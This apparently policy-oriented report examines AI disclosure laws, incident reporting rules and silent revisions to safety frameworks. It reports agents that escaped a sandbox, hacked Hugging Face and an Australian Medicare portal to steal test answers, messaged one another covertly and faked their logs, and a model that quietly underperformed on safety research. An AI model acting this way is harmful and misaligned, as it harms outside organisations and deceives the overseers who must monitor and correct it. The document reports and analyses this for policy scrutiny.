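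The comparison with food labels is helpful, but it makes the law seem slightly more demanding than it is. A food label names each ingredient, while a summary as general as OpenAI's is closer to a label that lists "plants and minerals". A summary that vague weakens both sides' arguments, because it can hardly reveal a trade secret but also gives consumers little information. If California required more detail, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's trade-secret argument would be stronger.

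The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI. AB 2013 remains in force, and the lower court has paused its proceedings. The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

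The court's reasoning could still affect other disclosure laws. In 2024 the same court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech. AB 2013 is easier to defend because it requires facts about a product rather than opinions on a controversial subject. SB 53 may fall in between, because a company's plan for preventing its internal models from escaping is important to the public but has less to do with what a customer is buying.

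Bernal also distinguished laws that make a company address the public directly from those that make it report to the government. If xAI wins on free speech grounds, states may find confidential reporting easier to defend and move towards it, whether or not it is the better policy.

In its motion in the lawsuit, xAI presents its model card as a service to consumers because the card covers performance and political bias, but it treats training data as property. xAI therefore accepts some disclosure as normal but disputes the core of the demand for openness about data, which is a more serious challenge than an excuse for an incomplete summary.

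### Dividing a report on internal use

Public and confidential disclosure can be combined. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a general report on the models they use internally and give regulators or trusted evaluators a more detailed one. Their proposal covers any model that does important work in building or running the company's AI, even if customers can use it too, because a model that writes training code poses much the same risks either way.

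They leave companies to decide for now exactly what to publish, but their suggestions for reducing the risks of disclosure imply roughly this division:

| Subject | Public report | Confidential report | Reason for the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to models on sale | The facts, after a short delay | The facts at once | Rivals could learn of a new model early |
| Computing power for internal models | A rough or adjusted figure | Exact figures | Rivals could work out the company's strategy |
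| Tasks | General types, such as coding | The systems involved and how independently the models work | Working methods are valuable |
| Safeguards | The main types | Technical details and weaknesses found in tests | Attackers or a misaligned model could exploit them |
| Access | The general rules | Which employees have access | The details are sensitive |

Companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff reported becoming four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model, and that it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before wide internal use. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report such information at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. Reports issued only when a model is released would miss a good deal, because internal models can change at any time.

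Because a long report would be a burden, they prioritise four topics: how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards apply, which worrying behaviour the company looks for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. They suggest that data on human review may belong in a confidential report, since it could expose gaps in oversight.

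This last suggestion is less convincing than the others. An attacker couldn't tell from a percentage which changes nobody checked. Publishing it might embarrass the company, but embarrassment isn't one of SB 53's grounds for redaction, and outsiders would want to know if the figure was low. The company could publish the percentage and keep the details of its review methods confidential.

Dividing the report would not ensure that it is accurate. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to mislead, because officials can later hold their published frameworks against them. But outsiders cannot test an internal model, so a false statement about one could go unnoticed for years.

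METR tried a partial solution in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and it published an assessment of the risks across all four companies. Readers got an independent judgement without seeing the confidential evidence behind it. But participation was voluntary, so any of the companies could refuse next time.

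## Incident reporting and the 2026 OpenAI cases

System cards and safety frameworks describe how a company expects its models to behave, while incident reports describe cases where something went wrong. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why a government might demand incident reports. Companies may not volunteer their worst failures, so required reports narrow the information gap between developers and officials. Real cases also help governments prepare for future incidents and can help settle disputes about what models are likely to do.

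The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident so narrowly that the best-known AI incident of 2026 probably did not qualify.

### What companies must report

The three states require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident", which each law defines using the same four categories.

| Category | What has to happen | Must someone suffer harm? |
|---|---|---|
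| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, which leads to death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk becomes real, such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage | Yes |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
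| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |

If a spy stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that governments would want to know about such events before the harm occurs. Officials would almost certainly learn of an incident that killed more than 50 people without a report.

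California's deadline for reporting an incident is normally 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The report needs little more than the date and a brief summary. It goes to the state, not to the public, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED notes in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

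### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected a breach of its systems. An AI agent had carried out the whole attack, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face had stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

On July 20, OpenAI disclosed that, in a different incident, it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The next day it revealed that its models were also responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the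 test, apparently without being told to do so.

KQED reported later that week that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. It warned that the silence of Meta, Google DeepMind and others did not mean they had had no such incidents. Within days, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

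These disclosures are some evidence of a norm of voluntary disclosure, since the news was embarrassing and no state law seems to have required the companies to publish it. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and might have traced it to the company. Anthropic and Meta came forward when the press was already asking how common such incidents were, so disclosure was probably less damaging to them than it would have been a month earlier.

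A fuller account appeared in late August, when OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the two groups reported that around 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Readers therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI knew at the time.

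### Why OpenAI probably didn't have to report it

Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena divide that category into three elements and find some doubt about each.

The first is whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception, but they may simply have used every means available to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs reported in August make deception much easier to argue.

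The second element excludes behaviour that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills on a set task in a closed environment, not to make models deceive it or attack a real company, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

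The third element is the hardest to satisfy because the incident has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a theft of test answers is far less serious than mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The incident did show that the models could hack on their own, but most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential for harm to some degree. However, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that escape their developer's control. A prosecutor could argue that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together made such a catastrophe look more likely.

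All three elements must be present, so a company can decide not to report if it has a reasonable argument against any one of them, and nobody outside the company has the facts when it decides. Arnold and Llerena see this as a basic design flaw, because the duty to report depends on whether a model was deceptive or the risk had grown, and officials need a report to find that out.

The state agency that receives the reports agreed that the attack did not have to be reported. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The agency's view is not a court ruling, and Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about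 the logs.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the reporting threshold is high and the reports are confidential, the public cannot tell a company with nothing to report from one that ignores the law.

Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. The bill defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting autonomously without a user's request and critical failures of safety controls. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about the third element. The bill's annual audits might have made more difference, since an auditor could have examined the test environment before anything escaped from it.

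### The Medicare breach and other cases

Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that by October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. At least one case became public without OpenAI disclosing it first. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking the company to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

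The most serious publicly known delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not find out until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

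This case exposes another gap in the state laws. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell an organisation that a model has attacked it. California law requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes, but a company cannot disclose an attack it hasn't noticed. A duty to notify victims would have helped Australia more than a report to California officials.

Even that duty would depend on the developer noticing the attack. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only in September, a deadline that starts at discovery would have changed nothing. Such deadlines can favour companies that monitor their models poorly, because they discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

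### California's investigation and lawsuit

In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His office already had some influence over OpenAI because in 2025 he helped clear the company's restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). On September 30 he served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

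Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court under two long-standing areas of law, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His office's *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that lawmakers wrote it broadly so that it would reach new kinds of misconduct. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that harms or endangers the community as a whole.

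California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, would each face a penalty of $2,500 per violation (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). Each penalty is small for OpenAI, but a court could count many violations by treating every misleading statement, or every person a statement reached, as a separate one.

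The claim about misleading the public matters most for disclosure. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office compares what OpenAI told people with what it allegedly did:

- OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them.
- It knew that its models could behave unpredictably and destructively, yet it removed their safeguards during experiments.
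- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- By its own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

If the last point is true, it is strong evidence against any claim of constant oversight. It does not by itself prove deception, because a company can sincerely believe in a monitoring system that turns out to be poor. The earlier warning signs therefore matter to the state's case. If OpenAI saw them and kept repeating its assurances, it will find it harder to argue that the attack surprised it.

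### The figure of 80 incidents

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is over four times the number of cases OpenAI had published by mid-October. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a loss of control could be brief and harmless, and one published case might cover several events. Even if many of the incidents were minor, outsiders could not know that without at least a short description of each.

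The state says it could not get those descriptions either, and accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI allegedly responded to subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office to share information and would continue to do so. OpenAI thus disputes how well it has cooperated, but Pusateri did not argue that the state has no right to ask for information. Under the Nicaragua reasoning, OpenAI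 is contesting whether it followed the rule, which leaves the rule itself intact. However, a company facing a subpoena has little choice but to accept that rule in public.

In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vinyas (2026) argues that if OpenAI did stonewall the investigation, it is hard to believe the company's public statements about the importance of transparency are sincere.

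### Is the suit based on SB 53?

The complaint does not seem to allege a breach of SB 53. Its title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. Vinyas's summary of the alleged violations lists public nuisance, deceptive acts and unfair acts, but not SB 53. A breach could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats violations of other laws as "unlawful" business practices.

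The alleged facts come close to what SB 53 prohibits. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. SB 53 makes such commitments enforceable, and its maximum penalty per violation is 400 times that of the Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta has not explained the choice, but the older laws have some advantages for him. SB 53 mostly concerns catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could dispute whether an attack without casualties was relevant, or invoke the law's exception for good-faith statements. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive people, whatever the company intended. Courts have also interpreted that law for decades, but none has yet interpreted SB 53's main terms.

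The first major state action over a frontier model's escape depends little on SB 53, California's law for such models. The state did not receive a report of the attack under SB 53 and apparently did not need one to sue. A company not covered by SB 53 could face the same kind of suit.

### Whether liability encourages accuracy or silence

A company that gets into trouble for a false assurance can improve its safety practices until the assurance is true, or it can stop giving the assurance, which is much cheaper. Its lawyers might replace "we monitor our models continuously" with "we aim to apply appropriate monitoring", which almost nothing the company did could contradict.

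SB 53 limits how much a large developer can cut back its disclosures, because the developer's framework must still cover the required topics, even if only vaguely. The nuisance and unfairness claims also give companies a reason not to rely on silence, because those claims concern how OpenAI tested its models and would remain even if it had said nothing about safety.

The incentives are worse for incidents. California is using the incident count OpenAI gave it against the company, and a developer that had never counted its incidents would have had no number to give. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems,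 but any developer that kept such incidents secret has avoided the attention altogether.

Still, secrecy has not protected OpenAI. The complaint emphasizes what the company withheld, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives the alleged obstruction as much prominence as the hacking. After reading the complaint, some rivals might decide to publish their incidents before an investigator asks for them, while others might decide to keep fewer written records.

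Liability for false statements can make companies more careful about what they say, but it works best alongside a duty to report incidents. If every developer had to report the same kinds of incident, a company could not gain by staying silent, and its honest reports would no longer make it look worse than its competitors. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that officials get the information without punishing the companies that looked hardest for problems. This would suit near misses better than an attack like the one on Medicare, where the victim needs to know who was responsible.

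### Attempts to widen the rules

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI's global affairs team used a LinkedIn post to ask California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

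The proposal would fix part of the problem with discovery, because a company that has to monitor its models will find more incidents. Its definition would clearly cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would leave out some other serious events. According to the state's complaint, swarms of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. That attack would not count, because the systems belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI's request also emphasised monitoring and security more than disclosing what the monitoring found.

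OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web. It had lobbied against the bill in 2025 and supported it only after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, found OpenAI's claim to support the law "a little funny" for that reason. But he welcomed the request, since many policymakers do not yet understand that a model can be dangerous before its release. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

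Others suspected that the request served OpenAI's business. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that the company could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for holding them back. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that cannot afford large safety teams. OpenAI had made the same argument against state rules in 2025, when it told Newsom that young firms, unlike large ones, often could not absorb compliance costs.

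Kimura's objection carries less weight for SB 53 than for a law with a lower threshold, because a firm that can afford to train a model large enough to be covered can probably afford monitoring too. The costs are not trivial, though. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura accepted that the rules might both favour OpenAI and be necessary.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the California legislature's session, and it was unclear whether there was time to change the law. The legislature seems not to have changed it. After the session ended, Mission Local still described a reporting duty limited to a few kinds of incident and quoted officials defending it.

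Arnold and Llerena's proposals go further than OpenAI's. They would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public could learn from an incident. A company would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security, whether or not anyone was harmed. For most incidents, it could send a simple notice first and a full report once the emergency was over. Officials could demand further details, such as how hard the test environment was to escape from, what instructions the models had received and how long the company took to notice.

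They also want agencies to be able to adjust the categories as they learn which incidents matter. New York's new office comes closest to having this power, while in California only the legislature can change the definition.

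## Missing, late and quietly changed disclosures

In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI released prominent models without the safety documents that usually accompanied a launch. No law on frontier models was in force yet, so the companies did not risk a fine. Their explanations and other people's reactions are therefore unusually good evidence of what people expected of them.

### Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

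Google gave the public free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and advertised it as its most capable model yet. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had published no safety results for the model, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to report on every significant new model. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of more powerful AI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on April 3 that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental".

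Google published a short card on April 16, 22 days after the launch, and a fuller one on April 28. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the first version "meager". Meta's card for Llama 4, which came out the same month, was about as short and drew similar criticism.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on August 29, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments. They asked for a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluations of future models. In an accompanying statement, Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of a dangerous race if companies like Google treated their commitments as optional. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked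 the model. However, the company had given the institute access only after the launch.

Whether Google broke its commitments depends on how strictly one reads them. The White House commitment had no deadline and the Seoul commitments did not mention a card for each model, so Google could claim to have complied with both. But anyone deciding in late March whether to use the model had no safety results to read. Calling the model "experimental" was also a weak excuse, because Google was offering it to everybody.

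The lawmakers had no commercial reason to object, so their letter is some evidence that people outside the industry saw publishing a report promptly as an obligation. The evidence is limited because a campaign group was behind the letter and most members of Parliament did not sign it. Google does not seem to have lost customers or staff over the affair.

### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on February 2, 2025, but only for subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the system card on February 25, when it extended the tool to cheaper subscriptions, which suggests that it regarded the first launch as limited. Customers had been using the tool for three weeks before OpenAI disclosed, in the card, that it rated the tool a medium risk for cybersecurity.

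In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and decided not to publish a card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model". TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) noted that safety reports were fairly standard in the industry and that GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3, were more advanced.

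This explanation fits the system card policy OpenAI described in its OECD report, published the day after the launch, better than it fits the White House commitment. That commitment also covered GPT-4.1 if the comparison is with the leading models of July 2023, such as the original GPT-4. In May, OpenAI opened a web page with safety scores for several models, including GPT-4.1, which gave readers some of what a card would have contained.

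xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 without a safety report. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results. It released a model card on August 20, six weeks after the launch, and does not appear to have explained the delay. On the same day it replaced its draft safety framework, about three months later than it had promised.

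Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised xAI's launch. Marks called it reckless and a break with the best practices of other major labs. An employee who accuses a rival of breaking a standard makes it harder for their own employer to ignore that standard. Still, xAI could have dismissed the criticism as self-serving, because both men worked for rivals and OpenAI had itself skipped a card three months earlier.

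### How the explanations compare

Google also gave a milder excuse in April 2025, telling reporters that a report on a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was "coming soon".

| Explanation | Who gave it | What it implies about the rule | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Experimental" | Google, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | A finished release needs a card | Anyone could already use the model |
| "Not a frontier model" | OpenAI, for GPT-4.1 | A frontier release needs a card | The company decides where the frontier is |
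| "Coming soon" | Google, for Gemini 2.5 Flash | The model needs a card, but not on release day | Without a date, the card is never overdue |
| No explanation | xAI, for Grok 4 | Nothing | Outsiders cannot tell whether the company accepts the rule |

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception to it. By that reasoning, Google and OpenAI supported a norm of publishing safety reports when they claimed exceptions to it. OpenAI's exception for models below the frontier weakens the norm more than Google's exception for experimental models. Google's exception ends when a model becomes a finished product or is withdrawn, but under OpenAI's, a model below the frontier never needs a report, however many people use it.

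Self-interest explains these cases about equally well. A company that only wanted to launch quickly and still look responsible would have made the same excuses. The companies also did not delay their launches to comply, which would have been better evidence of a norm. Google and xAI could have waited a few weeks and launched with a card, and OpenAI could have done the same with Deep Research. If there was a norm in 2025, it was to publish a report eventually. That matches the Stanford index for that year, in which most companies did not earn the point for publishing risk results at release.

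### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, exposes a large developer to a fine if it breaks its own safety framework (*California Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The first prominent accusation of such a breach came within six weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

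At this level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

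Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan or had not updated it in time. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work.

OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. When it could not rule out dangerous hacking skills, it assumed that the model had them. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy either, but it treated the lack of a demonstration as a reason to leave out the safeguards. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". The company may mean something more demanding by long-range autonomy, but a reader of the framework could not have known that before the release.

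The Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no authority appears to have published a finding since. The California Attorney General's November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but it centers on the July attack on Hugging Face.

The attack revived the argument. In February OpenAI had relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but the models that broke into Hugging Face worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. Several experts argued in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

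OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. Johnston conceded that the threshold was open to dispute, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and outsiders did not know how severe the flaws in the attack were. In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which implies that it had not rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, as Critical.

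In both disputes OpenAI accepted, or at least did not deny, that its framework binds it. Disputes over how to apply a rule usually do little to weaken it. But SB 53 now gives large developers little choice about accepting their own frameworks, so OpenAI's response is weaker evidence of a norm than Google's excuses were in 2025. Vague wording also suits a company that wants credit for a strict policy without the constraints, particularly if it can explain what the policy meant after releasing the model.

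### Changes that companies did not announce

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often companies change their safety frameworks without telling readers. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and everything the companies had published to explain their revisions. Seven of the developers had revised their frameworks.

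Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how firmly the company was bound, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

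Companies had published such an account for eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change, or the type of change, and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The general subject, but not what had changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's main figure, that 64 percent of the changes were silent, combines the last two rows. Most people would probably call only the last row silent, but the middle row matters too, because readers would have to compare the two versions themselves to find out what had happened. Some examples show the range:

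- Anthropic weakened its 2023 promise to pause development. In the 2024 version it promised, for models that needed the next level of safeguards, to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account.
- OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. In April 2025 it made outside evaluation a matter of its own discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covered this.
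- Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x". It deleted the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve. In its changelog it wrote only that it was "adjusting" the schedule.
- Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models and stated this plainly in its changelog.

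Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version number. Most replacements corrected typos or links, but Meta's replacement narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, dated June 30, 2026, contains 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or moved a commitment. For example, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in a standard test and adopted general criteria instead. By then SB 53 required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may have published a justification somewhere that Zhu did not find. Still, this is a more concrete sign of a possible breach than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because it does not depend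 on how anyone reads an ambiguous sentence. California does not appear to have acted on it.

xAI's lawsuit over training data sets it apart too, since OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without going to court, as Sokhansanj notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

Anthropic has the best record in the study but still left gaps. It is the only company that publishes redlines, which are copies with every edit marked, and it has published them for five revisions. It did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, which made 86 material changes. It explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause unilaterally, but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also withdrew three earlier versions of its separate SB 53 compliance framework, so readers cannot check that framework's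 changelog against them.

### Are the frameworks getting weaker?

Zhu reports that 75 percent of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions weakened, removed or moved a commitment. This figure overstates the trend because it leaves out 173 new commitments, which would lower the share to 48 percent. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it weakened a commitment in one respect but strengthened it in another.

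Companies clearly identified 48 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment but only 30 percent of those that weakened, removed or moved one. They failed to mention the two kinds at all about equally often (30 and 33 percent), but when they did mention a change, they were vaguer about the second kind.

A company protecting its reputation would behave this way. Another, more innocent explanation is that the people who write a changelog may describe the new parts they worked on and overlook what went missing. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

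The study has serious limits. Zhu wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. The other coders were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied. Their coding closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had announced them. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that companies had not mentioned at all fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the broader figure barely changed. Counting by section of the document instead of by commitment also lowers the 64 percent figure to 49. Zhu did not compare AI with another industry, so it is unclear whether these rates are unusually high.

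The new laws have not obviously helped. The broader rate of silence was 60 percent in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. SB 53 requires companies to justify a change, but they can do so in general terms without listing what they altered. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. This would be little work for companies, which presumably know what they have edited.

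There is little sign of a norm against quiet changes. To identify a norm, Jurkovich looks for a reaction when it is violated, but people cannot react to a change they have not noticed. A missing system card is obvious on launch day, but spotting a sentence missing from a revised framework requires keeping the old version and comparing the two, as the Midas Project does with a public tracker of AI companies' policies.

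### Bad news that companies chose to publish

Google and OpenAI have also published findings that made them look worse. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch bad behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The mistake had made the model's reasoning a less reliable guide to what it was doing.

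OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported a more embarrassing result. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented coding tasks as AI capabilities research, but only about 10 percent when it presented matching tasks as safety research. The model did not reveal that it was doing worse work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company could not find the exact cause.

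No disclosure law seems to have required either company to publish these details, and outsiders would have struggled to discover them. OpenAI also took a legal risk by publishing its report on November 4, while California was investigating how well the company supervised its models and twelve days before the state sued. An admission that its monitors had failed could help the state's case. These disclosures are better evidence of a norm than a system card full of good results, because a company that published only when it benefited would have had reason to stay silent.

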